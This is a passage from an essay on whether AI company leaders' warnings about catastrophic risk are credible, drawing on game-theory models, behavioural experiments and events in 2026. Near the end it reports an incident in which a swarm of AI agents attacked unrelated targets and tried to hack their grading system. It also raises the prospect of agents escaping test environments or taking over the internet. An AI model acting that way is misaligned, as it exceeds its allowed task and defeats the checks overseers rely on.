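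A hypothetical example shows how exaggeration can make a company's warnings less credible to a rival. Suppose a danger is real in 10 out of 100 cases, and the company always reports it. In half of the other 90 cases, the company picks out an alarming result and reports that. The rival sees 10 true warnings and 45 inflated ones, so a warning has only an 18 percent chance of being true. If the rival can check the evidence and catches nine out of ten inflated warnings without rejecting any true ones, a warning that passes has a 69 percent chance of being true. Checking therefore makes the company's true warnings far more useful, even if the company is no more honest.

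The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence itself. This is a problem for real companies because a rival that can reproduce a dangerous result probably has a model nearly as capable, and evenly matched rivals often have the most reason to race. An independent body that tests both companies' models might avoid this problem if both companies trusted it.

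### True warnings that help a rival catch up

Even a warning that everyone believes can make a race worse. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious weaknesses in widely used software. The announcement helped defenders to repair the software, but it also told competitors what Anthropic could build. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, studied this second effect by assuming that every warning is true and that anyone can check it. The game has four steps:

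1. Laboratory A privately learns whether its tests have found a dangerous capability, whether its research is at an advanced stage, and what a report would cost to prepare.
2. If it has found a danger, it publishes a warning or stays silent. If it has found nothing, it cannot warn.
3. After a warning, outside defenders fix the weakness, which lowers the chance of an accident that would hurt both laboratories.
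4. Laboratory B sees whether there was a warning, but not how advanced A is. It then keeps to its schedule or speeds up, which makes an accident more likely.

In Ding's numerical example, 70 percent of the laboratories that find a danger are advanced, compared with 10 percent of those that don't, so a warning from laboratory A suggests to its rival B that A is ahead. B benefits from speeding up only if A is advanced, because only then does B have a lead to close. The confirmed danger gives B a reason for caution, but after a warning B still does better by speeding up if the chance that A is advanced is above 60 percent.

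If A values a warning at 4 units, the only stable outcome is for B to speed up after 61 percent of warnings. B gains by speeding up only if the chance that A is advanced is above 60 percent, and that chance depends on how often B speeds up. If B sped up after every warning, advanced laboratories would have the most to lose by warning. Only 8 percent of those that found a danger would report it, compared with 25 percent of the others. A warning would then mean only a 44 percent chance that A was advanced, and B should not speed up. If B never sped up, both kinds of laboratory would report equally often, the chance would be 70 percent, and B should speed up. Speeding up after 61 percent of warnings discourages just enough advanced laboratories that the chance is exactly 60 percent, and B does equally well either way.

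Each warning still lowers the chance of an accident by about 0.6 percentage points on average. The defenders' repairs cut it by 3 points. Speeding up adds 4 points but happens only 61 percent of the time, so it adds about 2.4 points on average.

Ding proves a more general result for the case where A gains nothing from warning except a lower risk of an accident. Let *L* be A's loss in an accident, *σ* the reduction in risk from the repairs, *d* the increase if B speeds up and *x* the chance that it does. A will warn only if

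*L*(*σ* − *dx*) ≥ cost of the report + expected loss of its lead.

The right side is positive, so the left side must be too, which means the repairs remove more risk than B's reaction adds. Since the accident would hurt both laboratories, A's decision to warn is evidence that the warning makes both safer. The decision is a kind of costly signal, except that B already believes in the danger and instead learns that revealing it was worthwhile.

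Outside rewards remove this guarantee. If A also gains praise, publicity or legal protection, it may warn even when the effect is harmful:

| Value of a warning to A | Chance that B speeds up | Effect of each warning on accident risk | Effect across all projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no outside reward) | 11% | −2.5 points | −0.020 points |
| 2.475 (safest level) | 37.5% | −1.5 points | −0.039 points |
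| 4 | 61% | −0.6 points | −0.024 points |
| 7 | 100% | +1 point | +0.077 points |

A small reward helps because it prompts laboratories to give warnings they would otherwise withhold. A large reward prompts even more warnings, but B responds by speeding up more often, and eventually the warnings do more harm than good. All the warnings are true, so an outsider who checked only their truth would miss this harm. According to Ding, Altman dismissed Anthropic's April announcement as "fear-based marketing". If he was right that Anthropic gained commercially from it, the warning could still have been true, but Anthropic's willingness to give it would no longer be evidence that doing so made people safer.

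Ding also adds a confidential channel through which A can warn defenders without telling B. Even if this channel reaches somewhat fewer defenders than a public warning, adding it makes the total reduction in accident risk more than six times as large. B then speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings, instead of 61 percent. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report use the confidential channel. The rest still warn in public because more defenders hear them and B is now much less likely to react.

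When warnings bring little reward, as in the top row of the table, the model has a second equilibrium in which nobody warns, because everyone expects B to treat any warning as proof of a big lead and speed up. Ding rules this out by arguing that B should attribute an unexpected warning to a laboratory that isn't advanced, since such a laboratory has less to lose by warning. Real competitors might not reason so carefully, and laboratories could then keep withholding warnings.

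The results also depend on B being able to catch up. If A's lead were too large to close, news of it would discourage B, and a warning would no longer risk speeding up the race. Real warnings also contain more information than Ding's do. For example, Anthropic published test scores with its warning in April, so competitors did not have to guess at its progress.

Some evidence suggests that AI companies react to news of each other's progress. Ding cites OpenAI's report that it began working on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough. But those rumours carried no warning of danger. Ding admits that public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's April warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. To find out, a researcher would need to know what OpenAI had planned before the warning and to separate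 faster work on new models from wider access to defensive tools.

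## Experiments on excuses, hypocrisy and belief

Companies rarely publish their plans, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a warning or an excuse changed what a company did. Experiments can isolate these effects, but most of the relevant ones involve mice, charitable donations, plane tickets and solar panels rather than AI.

### Ten euros for a mouse

In the best-known of these experiments, *Morals and Markets* (Science, 2013), the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people €10 to let a healthy young mouse die. Participants first watched a video of mice being killed with gas, and the deaths they agreed to were real.

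Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46 percent took money to let a mouse die. Another 72 people bargained in pairs of one buyer and one seller, with the seller looking after a mouse. Each pair could split €20 if they let the mouse die, and 72 percent of the sellers agreed to this for €10 or less. In a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, 76 percent of the sellers did, according to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*. Falk and Szech concluded that "markets erode moral concerns", according to the press release *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013).

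If Falk and Szech were right, competition by itself might make AI companies more willing to do harm. But Breyer and Weimann (2013), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argued for the opposite interpretation of the results. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, criticized the comparison because people who decided alone chose once, while pairs bargained ten times and Falk and Szech counted the lowest price each seller would accept in any round.

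Bartling and his co-authors ran a version in Zurich with 666 participants. They offered up to 20 Swiss francs to people who would cancel a 60-franc donation, enough to pay for surgery on a leprosy patient in India. They varied the number of rounds separately from the bargaining. The table shows how many people would cancel the donation for 10 francs or less:

| | One round | Ten rounds, lowest price | Ten rounds, median price |
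|---|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41.2% | 69.4% | 57.1% |
| Two people bargain | 41.8% | 74.5% | 56.6% |

Repeating the decision had a large effect, partly because someone who chooses ten times has ten chances to lapse, but bargaining made almost no difference when the number of rounds was the same. Of the 98 people who made the decision ten times without bargaining, 41 never changed their price, and these 41 were no more willing to cancel the donation than people who chose once. Nearly all of the other 57 accepted 10 francs or less at least once.

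Judging people by the worst of their ten choices would usually be unfair, but this standard is more reasonable for a company that keeps releasing dangerous products, because one careless release may cause a disaster.

### One of eight

When two people bargain over a mouse's life, either can save it by refusing, so neither can say that someone else would have killed it. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) gave participants this excuse. They put 128 people into groups of eight, and each group decided the fate of eight mice. Anyone who agreed to the killing got €10, and all eight mice died if even one person agreed.

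In these groups 58.6 percent agreed, compared with 46 percent of the people who had each decided alone about one mouse, a difference that is only just statistically significant. Every group had at least one person who agreed, so all the mice died. The people who decided alone are probably the same people as the comparison group in the 2013 experiment, because the two groups have the same size and result.

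Simple arithmetic explains why being in a group matters to someone who cares only about consequences. Let *m* be how bad the deaths would feel, measured in euros, and let *p* be the chance that the other seven all refuse. A person who takes the money ends up with 10 − *m*. A person who refuses gets nothing, and the mice still die unless everyone else refuses too, so the expected result is −(1 − *p*)*m*. Taking the money is better when

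10 − *m* > −(1 − *p*)*m*, or *m* < 10/*p*.

Someone who decides alone knows that refusing would matter, so *p* is 1 and they take the money only if the deaths feel less bad than losing €10. If *p* is 10 percent, they take it as long as the deaths feel less bad than losing €100. The participants behaved roughly as the formula predicts. Those who thought their refusal was less likely to matter were more likely to agree to the killing, but about 18 percent of those who were certain it would not matter still refused.

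A second version used donations to a charity for children with cancer. When people decided alone, 39.7 percent kept €10 instead of giving the charity €15. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice destroyed all eight donations, 58.3 percent kept the money. The researchers then held an unannounced second round. Selfish choices rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups, whose members now knew that somebody had destroyed the donations, and by less than one point among people deciding alone.

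The researchers also had 30 groups choose one person at a time, with each person seeing the earlier choices. In the first round, 43 percent of the people who chose first were selfish, about the same as among those who decided alone. But once someone had destroyed the donation, about 95 percent of the people after them took the money. In the second round, 77 percent of the people who chose first were selfish. Early entrants to a race have less of an excuse than later ones because they have fewer others to point to, although Altman could already point to Google in 2015.

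The participants did not seem to be deceiving themselves about how little their choices mattered. The true chance that all seven others would donate was about 0.2 percent. Participants thought it was much higher, and 87 observers with no stake in the donation made similar guesses. Under the formula, at the true odds, people should take the money unless destroying the donation would feel worse than losing about €4,500, so participants could have used the excuse far more than they did.

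The rules of these experiments guaranteed that one selfish person was enough to cause the harm, whereas an AI founder has to guess whether a rival would build the same thing. The experiments also don't test the better-hands argument, because nobody could make the outcome less harmful by taking the money. Falk and colleagues give a real example that includes this argument. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia. He said that if Britain stopped them, it would be "vacating a space that would rapidly be filled by other Western countries", and that those countries would have fewer scruples.

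### Whether social norms limit the excuse

Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir ran a series of experiments to test whether people still use the replacement argument when others agree that the act is wrong. Their 2017 working paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, reported that people did not use the excuse when a social norm condemned the selfish choice. Without such a norm, people were more likely to act selfishly if someone else could do so in their place. The version published in 2023 says only that the data were "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm can limit the excuse.

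A year later Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, reported a less encouraging result. Five buyers and five sellers traded with each other, and every trade cancelled a €1.50 donation for measles vaccine. In some markets each trader could make only one trade or three, so anyone who refused reduced the total harm. In others any trader could make all the trades, so a refusal changed nothing if the others carried on. The least profitable trades gained the buyer and seller only 20 cents between them. The researchers counted how many people tried to trade on such poor terms:

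| Limit on each trader | Share who tried |
|---|---|
| One trade | 16% |
| Three trades | 32% |
| None | 83% |

The traders still rated trading as inappropriate, about equally so in all three kinds of market, and differed only in whether they followed the norm. A few greedy traders could not explain the result either, because trading was just as selfish when the researchers formed new groups of people with similar moral views.

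The researchers also showed some traders data from a busy earlier session and others data from a quiet one. Those who saw the busy session traded more, even though the data described a different group from the one they were trading with. This resembles what happens when people hear that a rival country is racing.

Both sets of results could be right. In the market, people repeatedly watched one another break the norm, which may have weakened it even though they all still accepted it. There isn't yet a settled norm against building frontier AI, and investors and governments often praise the people who do it. If norms are what keep people from using the replacement argument, little stops the heads of AI companies from using it.

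Ziegler and colleagues also revisited whether markets make people more selfish. Over four rounds in the market where each person could trade only once per round, 89 percent of traders cancelled at least one donation for no more than it was worth, compared with 59 percent of people who decided alone for four rounds. Because both groups had the same number of rounds, the difference suggests that markets have some effect beyond that of repetition.

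### What one sentence can do

In most of these experiments, the researchers changed how replaceable people really were, but Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, changed what participants read. They asked 2,369 Germans to choose between a flight from Munich to Paris for €85 and a train for €110 that would emit far less carbon dioxide. A fifth of the participants, chosen at random, had one of their choices carried out. If it was this trip, they received €25 if they had chosen the flight, or a donation was made to cut emissions if they had chosen the train.

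Some participants first read that the flight would leave anyway and that someone else might take it if they didn't. They were 5.5 points more likely to choose the flight than people who read nothing extra. The effect was similar but less certain for a choice between an ordinary and an organic T-shirt, and Danzer and Holzmann found no clear effect when people chose between apples from New Zealand and Germany. Participants who read the excuse also put the share of others who would fly 3.7 points higher. So people may find the replacement argument more convincing after hearing it, because they come to believe that more people would act selfishly.

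These figures come from a preliminary draft. Another group read only that seats were still available and that other people faced the same choice, which had no clear effect on what they chose. The draft compares this group and the group that read the excuse only with people who read nothing. Comparing the two groups directly would be a better test of the excuse itself.

A different excuse had a larger effect. Participants who read that their seat on the plane might stay empty were 12.1 points more likely to fly. An AI company could make a similar argument for releasing a model it has already trained, since most of the money is spent and withholding the model would seem wasteful.

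In *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence*, Holzmann (2026) tested whether being replaceable also changes people's support for rules. In an experimental market where purchases caused carbon emissions, some people were the only buyer, while others shared the market with a second buyer who could buy whatever they left. Those who shared the market were five points less likely to vote for a carbon price if the money would go to the state budget. Support did not drop under two other ways of spending the money. This is weak evidence that the replacement argument makes people fatalistic. The opposite result would also have been plausible, because a person who can't reduce emissions alone has more reason to want a rule that applies to everyone.

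### Seeing the evidence from one side

Falk and his co-authors found no sign of self-deception, but their participants had to estimate something fairly simple. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues studied the harder question of how much an injured motorcyclist should receive in damages. Babcock and Loewenstein summarised the results in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997).

The researchers gave 94 pairs of participants the same documents from a Texas accident case in which the plaintiff was suing for $100,000. In each pair, one person played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before negotiating, each guessed what a judge would award, and earned a bonus for a close guess. When pairs learned their roles before reading the documents, their guesses differed by about $18,500 on average, with plaintiffs expecting more, and 28 percent of the pairs failed to settle. When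 they learned their roles only after reading, the gap was about $7,000 and 6 percent failed to settle.

Most of the bias therefore seems to arise while people read the evidence. Once they know which side they are on, they give more weight to the facts that help it. Evidence about AI risk is even more open to interpretation than evidence about a traffic accident, so someone who studies it after taking a job at an AI company may honestly reach a more comfortable conclusion than they would have before. The result supports the idea that builders may revise their estimates of the danger, although the experiment was short and nobody's career depended on it.

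The researchers also found that telling people about the bias did not help much, because people expected it to affect the other side and not themselves. Asking them to list the weaknesses of their own case worked better, reducing the share of pairs that failed to settle from 35 percent to 4 percent. So Altman's awareness that the prospect of AGI can distort people's judgement may not protect his own. An AI company might do better to have its leaders write out the best case for stopping before each major decision.

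### Judging speakers by what they do

Climate change offers the closest studied parallel to AI executives who warn about AI. In 2016 Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber published two online surveys in which Americans read about a climate researcher who advised people to use less energy. The researcher's own energy use varied between descriptions. Participants found a researcher with a large carbon footprint much less credible and were less willing to follow the advice. In a 2019 follow-up, the same team found that a large footprint also reduced support for the policies the speaker recommended. The damage was much smaller if the speaker had since cut their own energy use.

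These results support part of the inference from conduct, since people do trust a speaker less when the speaker's behaviour conflicts with the message. But the surveys focused on the speaker's credibility and on support for the advice, and both can fall without people thinking climate change is any less dangerous. A patient may ignore advice from a doctor who smokes and still believe that smoking causes cancer.

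In 2018, Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which advocates followed their own advice. They examined a campaign for home solar panels in 58 Connecticut towns with 1.4 million residents. Volunteer organisers who had installed panels through the programme recruited 62.8 percent more households than organisers who had not.

The organisers who installed panels might have been more enthusiastic or more persuasive, so the researchers ran three survey experiments with 1,805 participants, randomly varying whether the organiser had panels. The effect appeared again. It came from what participants thought the organiser believed, because someone who had paid for panels probably did think they were worth having. This is the best evidence that people treat a costly act as a signal of belief.

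For AI executives, the equivalent of installing solar panels would be to slow down even though this would hurt the company. None of these experiments gave speakers a justification for their inconsistency, so they can't show whether a justification would lend more credibility to warnings from an executive who keeps building AI.

### Whether it helps to admit the inconsistency

Jillian Jordan and colleagues came closer to this question in their 2017 paper *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, which reports five experiments. They argued that people dislike hypocrites because hypocrites condemn acts they commit themselves, which falsely suggests that they behave well. Condemning a wrong improved participants' opinion of the speaker's own conduct more than a direct claim to behave well did. Participants also judged hypocrites more harshly than people who lied outright about their own behaviour.

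Participants did not think badly of hypocrites who admitted that they sometimes did what they condemned. Confessing to an unrelated fault did not help. The researchers used everyday wrongs, such as wasting energy.

By this standard, an AI executive who openly says "this is dangerous, and we are building it" should seem less hypocritical than one who only criticises careless rivals. But the participants were judging the speaker's character, and a person can seem honest without being convincing. The admission may also work less well for large harms, because people who would forgive someone for admitting to leaving the lights on may not forgive an admission of risking other people's lives.

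An executive can also disclose a financial interest. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment on such disclosures, with roughly 150 students. Some students guessed the value of the coins in a jar that they saw briefly from a distance, and others, who had a closer look, advised them. When the advisers earned more for accurate guesses, they suggested about $16 on average. When they earned more for high guesses, they suggested about $20 if they kept this secret and about $24 if they had to disclose it.

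The students who received the advice discounted it after the disclosure, but not by enough. Their guesses were higher and less accurate than when the advisers' interest was secret. The advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate once they had warned people, or they may have done so more because they expected the students to discount their advice.

Anthropic's prospectus also discloses a conflict of interest, but readers would find it harder to correct for. The students knew that their advisers wanted high guesses, whereas an AI company might exaggerate the danger to make its product look powerful or play it down to avoid regulation. Readers who know about the company's financial interest still don't know whether to raise or lower its estimate of the risk.

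### Experiments on warnings about AI

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether stories about extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. In three online experiments published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people worry more about catastrophe but no less about present harms, which remained their larger concern.

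This is good evidence against the idea that warnings of catastrophe crowd out other concerns, at least when people read a few headlines and answer questions soon afterwards. It doesn't rule out a similar effect on politicians or newspapers, which have limited time and space. The experiments also didn't test the effect of reassurance, because the headlines did not pair a warning with a claim that careful people were in charge.

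Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after they heard a longer argument. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard. He then discussed it for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments, and took questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys, which asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

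The average answer rose by about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this overstates the change because participants chose from seven ranges, so the median could move only from the middle of one range to the middle of another. Most people did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, 9 raised their estimate. None of the 10 self-described experts did, and 2 lowered theirs.

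The study had no control group, so the effect may have come from the argument or from spending an hour in a room with people who were worried about AI. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and may have felt pressure to give the answer the speaker wanted. Kestin and Soares, who reported the results and were also the two people on stage, acknowledge both problems. They did not ask people again weeks later, so the effect may have faded.

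Soares opposes building superhuman AI, so his audience did not have to reconcile his warning with his conduct. Neither this study nor the one by Hoes and Gilardi compared the same warning from the head of an AI company and from an independent scientist. A useful experiment would vary both the speaker and the justification, so that some people read only the company head's warning and others also read that rivals would build the technology anyway. It would measure perceived danger, the speaker's perceived honesty and support for regulation separately, because a justification could raise one and lower another.

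Such an experiment would need around 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 5 points, about the size of the effect that Danzer and Holzmann found. This assumes that about half of the people would normally give the answer in question. A study of a few hundred people could easily miss an effect large enough to matter in an election.

### From students to AI executives

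The experiments on audiences probably carry over to AI better than the experiments on people who use excuses. The participants who judged climate researchers and solar organisers were members of the public, and the question here is how the public reacts to AI executives. The main differences are that real listeners also hear from critics and that many already have an opinion of the company.

AI executives stand to gain far more from going ahead than the people who took €10, which should make an excuse more tempting. But they also have advisers, months to think and a public reputation to protect, while Falk's participants chose in private and collected their money in sealed envelopes. The size of the harm probably matters as well. Falk and his co-authors estimate from their model that only about 9 percent of people would kill eight mice for €10 if deciding alone, compared with the 46 percent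 who killed one. If people become more careful as the harm grows, the prospect of human extinction should restrain them more than the death of a mouse.

Nobody in these experiments risked suffering the harm they did to others, but an AI catastrophe could also kill the people who caused it. This should make executives more careful, unless they are convinced that a rival will cause the same catastrophe anyway. In that case, under the formula for the mice, they have little reason to refuse.

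Researchers also assigned people to groups at random, whereas AI founders chose to start their companies. An experiment on students can't show how such self-selected people respond to an excuse. Babcock and Loewenstein did find a similar bias among professionals when they asked the leaders of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which nearby districts were comparable to their own. The union leaders tended to name districts with higher pay, and strikes were more common where the two sides' lists differed more. The leaders' real responsibilities and long experience of negotiating don't seem to have stopped them from favouring their own side.

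## The warnings from inside AI companies in September 2026

Real warnings reach far more people than an experiment does, but researchers cannot control what else those people hear that week. Between 6 and 12 September 2026, a departing researcher, a safety lead, a chief scientist and two chief executives at OpenAI and Anthropic warned the public about the technology their companies were building. Many of their colleagues had signed a joint letter in July.

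### The employees' letter

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development across the industry. The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,224 by the next day (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

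The signatories turned to the government because of the race. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". But some signatories help create that pressure. Dario Amodei signed, along with several other Anthropic founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

On the evening of publication, Andrew Trask compared the signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, so employees who hadn't signed didn't necessarily disagree.

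ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) went further than the letter, which asked only for the means to slow down later, so people could sign even if they thought a slowdown would be premature. Some signatories did want one, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it.

Nate Soares complained that the letter was too soft. Its phrase "emerging risks" could mean models breaking out of their test environments or machines replacing humanity, and he suspected most readers would think of the first. Mowshowitz thought the ambiguity was deliberate and worthwhile, because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures. The letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but poor evidence of how likely they think a catastrophe is.

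Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who quit OpenAI in 2024, became more optimistic that the world would choose wisely, largely because of the letter. The letter also made Mowshowitz more hopeful about human survival. Both already believed in the danger, and they learned from the letter that many insiders would support doing something about it. A warning can therefore lower the perceived risk for people who already accept that the danger is real.

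### Seven days in September

In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) described a night in 2023 when early results convinced him that he would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in his lifetime. He now expected AI to drive more and more of its own development. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his conclusion that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards. Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards.

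OpenAI had released its GPT-6 Astra model three days earlier. On the same day as the essay, it reported that AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work in its research organisation. By mid-August its median researcher was spending more than $600 a day to run models, at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

In a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, Mowshowitz (2026) highlighted Pachocki's promise that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". He also noted Pachocki's admission that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but was concentrating on AI research, because it wanted automated researchers to help with alignment. Mowshowitz would have preferred the opposite choice. Pachocki's reason may be good, but a company that can choose which abilities to develop can't blame all of the danger on its rivals.

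Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September in seven posts on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He also said he had heard executives and senior researchers express fear in private and then choose milder words for the press.

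Coxon also addressed the inference from conduct by explaining why people who believe this are still building AI. He said that many at OpenAI had not deeply taken in what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk". Coxon had worked among people who held this better-hands argument and had come to reject it. He objected that such a gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", and that rushing to solve alignment would require extraordinary confidence that there was no better way. He thought American companies could now agree to pace themselves, but that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

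Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

Others repeated these statements in stronger forms. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes Hubinger accurately but then describes Anthropic as not on a path to finding a plan, which is more definite than what he wrote. The technology blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, changed his estimate to more than 10 percent "this decade". If a 10 percent risk is spread evenly over the ten years to September 2036, the part that falls before the end of 2030 is

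1 − 0.9^0.43 ≈ 4.4 percent.

On that assumption, which Hubinger did not make, the blog's version more than doubles the risk.

Within two days, 100 million people had seen Coxon's posts, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. By 13 September, paddo had counted 169 million views, 28 times as many as for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. But one person can account for several views, and a view doesn't show that anyone read the posts or believed them.

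That week Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow its most advanced work, perhaps together with other laboratories, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*. On 11 September he told Fortune that a 10 percent risk of catastrophe was unacceptable and that companies could not let "egos or incentives for profit" get in the way. He did not think OpenAI could push capabilities much further without more progress on safety. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that he expected the heads of the leading companies to agree on a plan but would not give details.

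The next day, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" and gave two reasons for now wanting a slower pace. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

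He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked AI progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

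Amodei wanted companies, without halting training, to take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He argued that the pause others called for in 2023 had made little sense, because studying the models of the time was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. This fits the access argument, and it conveniently implies that Anthropic was right not to slow down earlier. But if researchers could learn so little about alignment from the models of 2023, access to them was a weaker reason to build a frontier company than Anthropic suggested that year.

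### What the companies changed by themselves

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" but announced no matching commitment. In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators.

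OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face incident, as Axios reported, and was working on a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. The pause was a bigger sacrifice than admitting evaluators, who may make broken promises harder to hide but don't slow development by themselves. Still, the pause is weak evidence that OpenAI's leaders fear extinction. A company whose agents have attacked another company has good reasons to stop and investigate even if its leaders think extinction is impossible.

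Amodei left most of the slowing down to agreements between companies or countries. He asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that competitors could discuss safety, and OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would be legal. Coordination does raise a legal problem, since competitors that agree to limit what they produce can look like a cartel. But antitrust law does not stop a company from slowing down alone, and the reason for not doing that is still the race.

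In November Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. On the influence argument, he wrote that a leading company can pull others more forcefully towards safer practices, but admitted that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thought Anthropic's record justified its strategy, but did not estimate how much the company had sped up the field.

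### Confirmation or marketing

Some commentators took the warnings as confirmation that the danger was real. On this view, the justification for joining the race makes the warnings more credible. Amodei had said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and paddo concluded from this that the two had never disagreed about the facts. Stanciuc saw "not hypocrisy but a trap", in which everyone believes in the risk and nobody can stop alone.

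Karpf granted that Amodei's concern was genuine. But Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf argued that people should take Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power.

Others did not believe in the danger, or did not believe the people warning of it. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, had earlier accused AI leaders of "doom trolling", a phrase that suggests they talk about catastrophe to provoke a reaction. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the worries "made up". Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, reports that President Trump and the Chinese authorities were also dismissive. According to Axios, Huang had just been talking about the arrival of AGI, so he seems to accept that the technology is very powerful.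 He also has a financial interest, because a slowdown could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. Rejecting Amodei's warning just because he has a motive would therefore mean rejecting Huang's reassurance too.

Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote on X that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists "to do the very opposite". He cited OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, told Axios that he wanted a formal policy on reporting incidents and that other companies lacked one too. This doesn't address Bores's criticism, which was about mandatory audits. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators doesn't fully address it either, because the promise is voluntary and the company can withdraw it.

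Bores's example also counts against the most popular cynical theory, that companies exaggerate the danger to get rules that keep out smaller competitors. A company with that plan should welcome expensive audits, which large firms can afford more easily than small ones. OpenAI might want different rules that suit it better, but its lobbying in Massachusetts looks more like an ordinary attempt to avoid regulation.

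### Alexander's rebuttal

In October, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argued in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* against three cynical explanations of the warnings: that they are meant to advertise how powerful the product is, to distract from present harms, or to win favourable regulation. He called all three "clearly false".

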